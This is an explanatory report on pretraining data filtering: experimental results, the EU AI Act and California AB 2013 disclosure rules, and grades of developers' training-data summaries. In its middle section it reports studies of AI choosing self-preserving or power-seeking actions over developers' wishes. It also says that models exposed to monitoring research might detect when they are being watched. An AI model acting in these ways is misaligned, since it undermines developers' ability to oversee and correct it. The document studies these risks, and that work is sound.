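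Every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi also took some of the documents they had removed and adjusted the model to predict them worse. This raised the amount of medical text needed for recovery twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens. A developer that used this method could truthfully say that it had filtered medical documents out of its pretraining data without disclosing that it had also used some of them to train the model.

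These results may not hold for the largest models. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, filtering did more damage as models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter. They cite GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English pages. The models with published sizes in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models now in use.

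### Text that shapes conduct

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering appears more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it could pick up such tendencies almost anywhere.

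In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because they have read text about AI behaving badly. Such text is common on the web, from science fiction to research papers on AI systems that deceive their developers. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web data. For another, they removed most text about AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the unfiltered web data. These documents showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

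They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI had to choose between two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. One action in each scenario was misaligned, meaning it put something like the AI's own survival or power ahead of what its developers wanted. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action on the larger of two question sets. For the last column, the researchers also instructed the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

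| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Text on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Text on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

A reader who knew about the filter would probably have predicted, correctly, that the model would make fewer misaligned choices. The reduction shrank from 14 percentage points before post-training to 4 afterwards, or 6 with the instruction. It was nearly 10 points when the researchers told the model only that it was an AI assistant, so the size of the remaining effect depended on a few words in the prompt.

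The same reasoning fails for the added text. Before post-training, a model that had read extra stories of AI misbehaviour behaved worse than the model trained on ordinary data, as most people would expect, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the documents on bad behaviour only during the last tenth or so of pretraining, the model ended up worse than the ordinary one, at 45% against 35%. To predict whether the added text would make the model better or worse after post-training, a reader would have needed to know what the developer added, when they added it, and why it had that effect, which the researchers explain only tentatively.

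The filtered model also did worse on a questionnaire about traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, scoring higher than the unfiltered model before post-training. Tice and colleagues think its answers were closer to random because it had a poor grasp of how an "AI system" should behave. They had the resources for only one training run per data mix, and two-option questions are a crude measure of conduct. Their post-training was also simpler than that of leading developers, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than deception or power-seeking. Better-targeted post-training might shrink the differences further.

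Removing toxic text can also backfire. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models, for example, became worse at recognising abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens once developers try to correct the model. They pretrained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text from C4, adding more text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, each time. They scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

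| Correction applied | C4 only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes, here away from toxicity. Someone who knew that a developer had filtered out toxic text would have correctly predicted that the uncorrected model was less toxic. The same prediction would have been wrong for every corrected version, the kind most people use, although the difference was small for two of the four corrections.

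Li and colleagues found that models trained on some toxic text had more distinct internal representations of toxicity, which may make it easier to correct. With steering, the benefit of toxic data peaked when it made up about 10% of the training data. Stronger steering reduced toxicity further but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained on 4chan. The experiment shows that "we removed toxic content" is weak evidence about the toxicity of a finished assistant, though it doesn't show that developers should train on abusive posts or that the same proportion would help a larger model.

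Filtering doesn't always make a model harder to correct. Rathi and Radford trained their medically filtered models to decline health questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford argue that a model can easily learn to decline a subject it has barely seen, whereas spotting toxicity requires judging how someone is using familiar words. If they are right, a reader would need to know what a filter targets and whether it removes tokens or whole documents to predict how the model will respond to refusal training.

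In some experiments, a trait has passed between models through text that never mentions it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that they instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes showed the same obsession. A reader who knew that the data never mentioned cats would have expected no effect. But fine-tuning on another model's output is very different from pretraining on web pages, and the later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. If so, the effect may not arise in pretraining. If it does, the concern would be text written by other models, such as the rewritten mathematics pages in Olmo 3's training data.

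### Testing the finished model instead

Opponents of a disclosure requirement could cite these failed predictions to argue that outsiders should just test the model, and for most purposes they would be right. A company building a health chatbot will learn more from asking a model 500 health questions than from reading how its developer filtered medical text. Tests also capture the effects of post-training, instructions and search tools, which a description of the filter leaves out. Tests of the corrected models ranked them correctly on toxicity and misaligned choices, while rankings based on their pretraining data were often wrong.

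Testing works less well when a developer claims that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. A model may fail a question because it never learned the answer, or because post-training has suppressed an answer that a little further training could bring back. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had received circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. The two kinds of model scored about the same when the researchers simply asked them questions. But after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models did no better on the questions than before.

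Rathi and Radford found a case where the first test was misleading. They used another post-training method to suppress medical knowledge in an unfiltered model. This model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, so it appeared to have the least medical knowledge. Yet at the largest size, it needed only one-thirteenth as much medical text to recover as the model with medical tokens removed. Outsiders could discover this by fine-tuning a model if they can download it, but if they can only query it, they would have to rely on what the developer tells them about its training.

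Tests can also give a false impression of what a model knows. On the original WMDP-Bio test, O'Brien and colleagues got 46% of the answers right by always picking the longest option. Three language models all answered the same 32% of the questions correctly when shown only the options. The strictly filtered model scored 49% on those questions and 35% on the rest, so a tester using the full set would have overestimated its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed the guessable questions before reporting their main results. They also caution that failed attempts to extract knowledge from a model can't prove the knowledge is absent, because a better attack might succeed.

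A description of a filter can't prove that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, given how much Anthropic's model still knew after filtering. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Readers could reasonably expect the model to know less about dangerous biology, but they couldn't tell whether the filter had removed a third of what it would have learned or nearly all of it. A developer would make a much stronger case by publishing how many of the relevant documents its filter caught and test results from before and after fine-tuning. Kyle O'Brien, joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune an open-weight model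 or supply the missing text in a prompt.

Companies that train open-weight models further have a more practical use for this information. Suppose a company wants to turn such a model into an assistant for doctors, but the model does badly on questions about infectious disease. If the developer filtered out the subject, the company will have to supply a lot of medical text. If the model has the knowledge but post-training taught it to decline, a small set of example answers might be enough. The first test may not distinguish between these causes. The company could find the cause by trying each remedy, but a sentence from the developer would save it the trouble. A regulator assessing an open-weight model before release could fine-tune it on the removed documents themselves and measure how quickly the knowledge returned.

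To interpret published test scores, outsiders also need to know whether the developer removed benchmark questions from the pretraining data. Testers can avoid memorised answers by writing new questions and keeping them private, but most people compare models by their scores on public benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they looked for questions whose answers models could guess from the options. They made sure to include a model that was unlikely to have seen the answers, which they could do only because its developer had reported that its training data ended in December 2023, three months before the release of WMDP.

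The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows how related text in the training data can distort a test of a model's conduct. They based their synthetic documents on one set of scenarios and kept a second set aside. Before post-training, the documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first set but left it at 40% on the second. A tester who used only the first set and didn't know about the documents would have concluded that the model had become more misaligned in general.

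A model's training data may also include descriptions of how researchers test and monitor AI systems. Tice and colleagues mention that developers might still want to filter out detailed discussions of how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning, since a model that had learned from them might be able to infer when someone was watching. An evaluator can't easily tell from a model's good behaviour whether it has learned to recognise the test. If the developer disclosed whether it had removed this material, the evaluator could better judge how far to trust the result.

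## What EU and California law require developers to say about filtering

Suppose a developer filters its pretraining data to remove descriptions of how researchers monitor AI systems. EU law would not require it to publish this. European regulators could obtain a description of the filter on request, but would have to keep it confidential. California law would require the developer to publish that it had cleaned its data and for what purpose, but perhaps nothing more specific.

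The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, calls developers "providers". Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act as directing sensitive information to narrower audiences under a duty of confidentiality. Most of what developers must record about filtering is confidential.

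The EU duties don't apply to every language model. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a threshold of 10^23 arithmetic operations in training, for models that can generate language or can generate images or video from text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, so they would fall below the threshold. The leading commercial models are far above it.

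### The EU's public summary

The Act requires the public summary to be "sufficiently detailed". Recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's aims, adds that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. The summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights under EU law. Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

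The Commission explains in the notice that it weighed these interests against trade secrets and decided to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". It requires specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a right under EU law. A photographer has the right to opt published pictures out of commercial training data, so they need to know how a developer handles opt-outs. The owner of the beekeeping forum has no right to a good score from a quality classifier, so under this approach the Commission had no reason to make the developer explain the classifier.

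The Act's wording also suggests that developers don't have to describe the documents their filters remove. It requires them to summarise "the content used for training", and they did not train on those documents.

The template starts with general information about the training data after processing. Developers report its size as one of three ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Reflection AI would choose the top range for Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens. Developers also describe the types of content and the languages covered, especially the EU's official languages. They mention regional or demographic characteristics only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report.

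These fields describe only the data left after filtering, so nobody can calculate a removal rate from them. In the invented example of dialect B, a developer could at most report the dialect's final 6.9% share, not its original 10%.

The template's second part, on sources, requires developers to name each large public dataset they used. A dataset is large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3% of the developer's public data of the same kind, such as text. If a developer's public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens after filtering, it must name any that contributes more than 300 billion. Heavy filtering can therefore keep a dataset's name out of the summary. A 2-trillion-token dataset filtered down to 200 billion would need only a general description.

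This part also contains the template's closest thing to a question about quality filtering. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must give "the general approach to selecting those parts". The Olmo 3 team kept under 4% of the Common Crawl documents it started with, so it arguably used only part of that dataset and would have to outline how it chose that part. But a developer could also interpret the field as covering which years or languages it downloaded. The Commission doesn't settle this in its notice, but it excludes "data selection practices" elsewhere in the template, which favours the narrower reading. Even under the broader reading, a developer might only have to write "we kept high-quality pages".

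A developer that runs its own crawler must name the crawler, give the dates of collection, explain how the crawler treated paywalls and robots.txt files, and describe the kinds of websites it visited. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it used, by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that runs its own crawler doesn't have to outline how it selected the pages, but one that ran identical filters on nearly identical pages from Common Crawl would.

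The domain list won't help the beekeepers much. If the forum is missing, it may have been too small to make the top 10%, or the developer may have filtered out every page. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain, but answering is voluntary.

Developers must also disclose synthetic data, meaning text or other material an AI model generated for training, and name the models that produced it if they are on the market. The requirement does not cover "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data". The Olmo 3 team would probably have to name Qwen3, which rewrote some of its mathematical pages, but not the language models that screened its PDF files for personal information. Quality classifiers are exempt for the same reason, although a classifier can affect far more of the data than a rewriting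 model does.

Only the third part of the template is about processing itself, and it has two compulsory fields. One concerns copyright. EU law allows companies to copy published works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and developers must describe how they identified and respected these reservations before training. They must also name the opt-out protocols that they or their dataset suppliers followed. They don't have to report how much text this removed, although *Apertus 1.5* showed that the amount can depend greatly on the method.

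In the other compulsory field, Section 3.2, developers must give a general description of their measures against content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. They don't have to reveal trade secrets. The Commission's examples of such measures are "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers". Developers use these tools for nearly every kind of filtering, but they have to describe only how they use them against illegal content. The Commission expressly leaves out "data selection practices", such as choosing documents that will make a model more capable.

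This field therefore leaves out much of the filtering that researchers have found to matter. The words on C4's blocklist are obscene but legal, so a developer using the list today would probably not have to mention it here. Most abusive language is also legal, as are the scientific papers that O'Brien and colleagues removed in *Deep Ignorance*, although a filter for terrorist manuals would be covered. If a developer ran the same classifier with one cut-off for illegal hate speech and a lower one for unpleasant comments, it would have to describe only the first use.

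A last field invites developers to add anything else about data processing that bears on people's rights. It is optional.

The Commission hoped the summary would help more than copyright holders, and suggests in its notice that information about the data's general characteristics could help downstream providers assess its diversity and guard against discrimination, and help researchers evaluate a model's limitations. Figures for the final dataset could serve these aims quite well, since a model learns from the pages that remain after filtering, regardless of why they were kept. Wettig and colleagues, for example, reproduced most of one classifier's effect on test scores just by matching the proportions of topics and formats in the data it selected. But the Commission decided not to require the exact mix of sources, and a developer can list its types of content without giving proportions,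 so the summary omits both the filters and the figures that might have substituted for them.

Developers must publish the summary by the time they put a model on the EU market, and must update it if they train the model further on data that changes the answers. The summary must cover all stages of training, and the requirement applies to open-source models too. For a model on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the developer of an older model can't recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, it may leave a gap and explain why.

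### What EU regulators and business customers can see

Annex XI of the EU AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain. The entry on training data includes "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". Developers must also record how they obtained and selected the data, how they detected unsuitable sources, and any methods they used to detect identifiable biases. Unlike the public template, the Act doesn't exclude filters that a developer uses to make a model more capable.

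Developers must disclose less to downstream providers. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires them to describe the type and origin of the data and their curation methods, but not how they selected the data or checked for unsuitable sources and bias.

Developers can organise all this with the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The items relevant to filtering are below, where "authorities" means the AI Office and national regulators.

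| Item | Suggested length | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing, such as cleaning | 300 words | On request | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | 300 words | On request | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | 400 words | On request | No |
| Measures against identifiable biases | 200 words | On request | No |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | 200 words | On request | No |
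| Reasons for key design choices in training | 200 words | On request | No |

These lengths leave little room for detail. The Olmo 3 team put its web pages through ten steps before any quality classifier scored them. A developer with the same system could spend 30 words on each step in a 300-word description, but only if it left out the classifier, its code, its PDF files and its post-training data. The form's example of filtering is removing "irrelevant content such as advertisements", an uncontroversial filter. No item requires a cut-off, a removal rate, a sample of removed pages or a copy of a classifier.

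Under the item on bias, developers describe any methods they used to address biases in the training data, and a developer that used none can say so. The form doesn't require them to check whether their own filters created a bias. A developer using a blocklist like C4's could fill in every field truthfully without finding out how the list had affected text in a particular dialect.

Regulators are more likely to learn about a hazard filter from the item on unsuitable sources. The form lists illegal content, non-consensual intimate images and unlawfully processed personal data only as examples, and what counts as unsuitable depends on the model's intended uses. A developer that removed virology papers from a general assistant's training data might describe the filter under this item or under data processing. Downstream providers see only the description of data processing, so they would miss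 a filter described only under unsuitable sources.

Companies that sign the code also commit to answering a downstream provider's requests for more information, normally within 14 days, if the provider needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to build with it. A provider building an assistant for doctors could reasonably ask whether the developer had filtered out text about infectious diseases. The developer may still withhold trade secrets, so how much the provider learns will depend on whether the developer considers the answer to be one.

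Authorities receive information only on request. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. Signatories also commit to giving the AI Office any information beyond the form that it needs for its work, which could include a filter's cut-off or its removal rates for different languages. Developers must keep each old version of their documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, so the AI Office could look into a filter years later.

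Under Article 78, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities must protect any trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings. The AI Office could presumably tell the public that a model performs badly in Romanian, but it would have difficulty publishing the filter that caused the problem. The code of practice encourages developers to consider releasing some or all of their documentation, but doesn't require them to.

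The Act exempts many open-source models from all of this confidential documentation. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't require the developer to release the training data or describe how it was filtered. Models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU, aren't exempt. Their developers must provide additional documentation, but the extra items in Annex XI cover testing, later adaptations of the model and its architecture, not data filtering.

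One reasonable argument for the exemption is that outsiders can test and fine-tune a model they have downloaded in ways they can't with one that stays on the developer's servers. But information about these downloadable models' filters is also the most useful to other companies, such as one adapting a model for doctors. Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an exempt open model would not have to describe its data processing to that company, and the public summary probably wouldn't mention a filter for lawful medical text.

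### Penalties, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can now fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, so a developer could be fined for misdescribing a filter that was itself lawful.

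The Commission has weaker grounds to act when a public summary is merely vague. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and may demand corrections. But most of the fields about filtering require only a general description or a general approach, and it is hard to prove that an answer is too general. The Office will not check whether a developer trained on particular works.

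The AI Office intends to start with technical discussions with developers rather than fines. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls these discussions "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue or intensify. The office keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Those powers include demanding access to a model and, at the extreme, having it withdrawn from the market.

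Within weeks, the Commission made its first formal move, sending more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests for information about their safety and security measures and how they train their models (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A Commission spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. The requests are preliminary to any formal investigation, and the Commission did not name the companies. Neither news report mentions filtering, but questions about model training or copyright opt-outs could easily lead to it.

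A few days before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus left unchanged both annexes and the articles on developers' documentation, confidentiality and fines. The law firm WSGR notes that it postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

Some of its other changes could still affect what developers know or reveal about their filters. Developers of AI models may now process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful biases. This gives a developer a clearer legal basis for testing whether its quality classifier removed more pages by one ethnic group than another, though the amendment doesn't require developers to look for bias. A developer may use sensitive data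 only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work, and it must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. It also can't share that data with anyone else, which would prevent an outside auditor from repeating the test on the same records.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers a system not meant for this purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. The law's introduction lists "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards, so developers of image models have a reason to document their filters and show them to regulators when challenged, though they don't have to show them to the public.

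The AI Office gained stronger powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as with most well-known chatbots. Its officials can inspect premises in the EU, examine data and records, and appoint outside auditors. These powers concern the finished systems, so it's unclear how far officials could use them to examine pretraining filters.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has no confidential tier, so developers must post everything they are required to disclose on their own websites. The law covers free and paid generative AI systems that are available to Californians and were first released or substantially modified on or after 1 January 2022. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and developers must post documentation again before each new release or substantial modification. ChatGPT's original 2022 release falls within these dates,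 whereas the EU gives developers until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 3111* requires "a high-level summary of the datasets", including twelve items:

1. Their sources or owners.
2. How they serve the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent.
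6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose.
10. When the data was collected.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether it used synthetic data.

The ninth item covers filtering. Developers must report "any cleaning, processing, or other modification" they carried out on the datasets, and the "intended purpose" of that work for the AI system.

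California's law covers more kinds of filter than the EU's public template does. Removing a document modifies a dataset whether the document was illegal, abusive, badly written or about viruses. The law makes no exception for filters that improve a model's capabilities, so a developer has to account for all its filters, including its quality classifier and its hazard filter.

But a developer doesn't have to disclose much. The first half of the item requires only a yes or no, and almost every developer's answer is yes. The purpose is more useful, but the law doesn't specify whether developers must give one for each filter or one for all of them together. "We cleaned the data to improve quality and safety" would arguably satisfy the requirement, and would be equally true of Olmo 3, Beam and the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Because the section doesn't define "high-level summary", it is difficult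 to argue that a developer had to disclose more.

A stricter reading that required developers to state a purpose for each filter would be useful. A developer that removed virology papers, for example, would have to write something like "to reduce the model's knowledge of dangerous biology". Evidence from matched models suggests that readers could usually infer from this that the model knows less about the subject, though not how much less. The stated purpose would also give a company that fine-tunes an open model the hint it needs, and California has no exemption for open-source developers. The EU's public summary would not provide that hint.

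Because of the words "by the developer", if Engineering Group offered its model in California, it could disclose its own copyright filter but omit the filters that the creators of its public datasets had already applied. A reader could use the dataset names to look for the creators' documentation, if any exists. The item may also not cover choices that a developer makes before it has a dataset, such as setting its crawler to skip a list of websites.

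The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either to help ensure security and integrity or to operate aircraft, and systems for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. It has no exception for small companies or trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in *xAI v. Bonta*, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech.

The section sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check what developers post. The likely route for enforcement is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state's attorney general and some local prosecutors sue businesses over unlawful practices and seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue under the same law only if they have lost money or property, and they would struggle to show that a vague sentence about data cleaning caused such a loss. It's unclear how a court would count violations.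 If a missing or inadequate posting counted as one violation per AI system, the penalty would be trivial for a large developer, while counting one violation per Californian user would produce an enormous sum.

### The two laws compared, filter by filter

The table below shows the minimum disclosure required for a closed general-purpose model sold in both the EU and California. In the confidential column, downstream providers also receive the description labeled "processing"; the other items are only for authorities that request them. The AI Office could ask for some of the details in the last column, but developers don't have to prepare them in advance. "Whether and why" means that the developer must disclose whether it modified the data and, if so, for what purpose. A single sentence covering all its filters might be enough.

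| Type of filter | EU, public | EU, confidential | California, public | Not routinely required by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures and protocols | Processing; selection | Whether and why, unless the crawler skipped the site | Amount of text removed |
| Illegal material | General description | Processing; unsuitable sources | Whether and why | Blocklists; lawful pages removed by mistake |
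| Personal information | Only if the developer treats it as illegal content | Processing; unsuitable sources | Whether and why | Share of documents masked or removed |
| Language, length and duplicate checks | Languages in the final data | Processing | Whether and why | Removal rate at each step |
| Quality classifier | Perhaps a general approach, for large public datasets | Processing; selection | Whether and why | Training examples; cut-off; whose pages it removes |
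| Toxic but lawful text | Nothing specific | Processing; perhaps bias measures | Whether and why | Cut-off; removal rates by dialect |
| Hazardous but lawful text | Nothing specific | Processing; perhaps unsuitable sources | Whether and why | Subjects removed; share of relevant documents caught |
| Benchmark questions | Nothing specific | Processing | Whether and why | Which benchmarks; the matching rule |

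## What developers have published about their filters

Developers can publish more than the two laws require. A few research groups and small companies have released nearly everything about their filters, while the largest developers have released a few sentences each. One way to judge these documents is by whether a reader could have used them to predict any of the filtering experiments' findings, such as a model's weakness in biology or a corpus's loss of two-fifths of the pages a classifier labelled African American English.

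### Datasheets, data cards and open projects

Researchers asked for this information before any law required it. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru and colleagues proposed that the creators of every dataset answer a standard list of questions, including whether they had removed any data, kept the raw version, and made their cleaning software available to others. Full answers would let outsiders compare the data before and after filtering, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares open models, still checks whether a developer has published a datasheet.

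A data card is a shorter document of the same kind, covering a dataset's origin, contents, processing and limits. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Creators had filled in every suggested section for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the cards for the popular datasets, the section on biases and limitations, where a creator would warn that a filter had removed one group's writing, made up only 2.1% of the text. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a survey in which only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face had a card of their own.

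Gaps in these cards also limit what is known about models trained on the datasets, because some developers, such as Engineering Group, leave nearly all the filtering to the creators of the public datasets they use.

The best documentation includes a filter's effects as well as its rules. Penedo and colleagues (2024) trained small models to compare possible filters for FineWeb, their public collection of English web text, and published the results in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They rejected a rule from C4 that deletes lines without closing punctuation, because it removed about 30% of the tokens. Instead, they dropped pages on which 12% of lines or fewer ended in punctuation, which removed about 10%. For the smaller FineWeb-Edu collection, they kept pages that a classifier scored at least 3 out of 5 for educational value and discarded the other 92%.

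That paper reports how the filters changed scores on common benchmarks. Other effects, such as those on dialects, take more work to find, because neither FineWeb's removal rates nor the step-by-step counts for Olmo 3 are broken down by who wrote the pages. But both teams released their quality classifiers, so an outsider can run them on texts by known authors. Wettig and colleagues could compare the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers only because both were public.

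The Swiss team behind Apertus has been about as open. In a presentation on the model, Schlag (2026) lists public training scripts, data pipelines, intermediate versions of the model and a 119-page technical report. The team describes its newer release in the Swiss National AI Institute's eight-page *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the document that the EU requires. The team names the toxicity classifier's underlying language model and the public dataset used to train it, adds that quality classifiers screened most of the datasets, and links to its code.

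Someone with only those eight pages could predict very little, because they contain no cut-offs or removal rates for any filter. The technical report does give some, such as the 5% of documents that the toxicity filter removed in each language. The links on those pages matter more than the text, but two of them were incomplete in July 2026. The team had published its code for preparing the first release's pretraining and post-training text but described the versions for Apertus 1.5 as "soon to come", though it wrote that the newer filtering was very similar. The team also started from collections that NVIDIA and Hugging Face had already scored and filtered.

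### How the EU summaries score

Most developers ignored the EU's requirement at first, when the Commission couldn't yet enforce it. Late in 2025, the policy group Open Future looked for the required summaries for new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral and found only brief passages in other documents, far less detailed than the template requires (*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*).

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for every summary they could find and graded them. Their method is now the main outside check on these documents. They turned the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer had named its crawler. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by the question's importance, and a second person checks the scores. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine a transparency grade, while those about accessibility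 and comprehension determine a separate grade for usefulness, meaning whether people could act on what they read. The grades run from A+ to F.

Blankvoort and colleagues found five documents, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Four were summaries from small or public-interest developers. Apertus got the highest marks, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The fifth was a file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, which resembled a summary but was not titled as one. In the file, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The file got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026)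 argued that if small teams could produce good summaries, well-funded companies could too.

The large companies' summaries arrived around the time enforcement began. By early August the researchers' group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 models still lacked one. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports average grades of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one. The count of 46 is preliminary and open to dispute. For instance, Google published one summary for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, in which it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, yet the lab lists that model as lacking a summary.

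The table shows some of the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the running list from which the December figures come.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
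| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

A developer's grade doesn't show whether it has explained its filters, because the lab grades developers on the information requested in the template, and very little of that concerns filtering.

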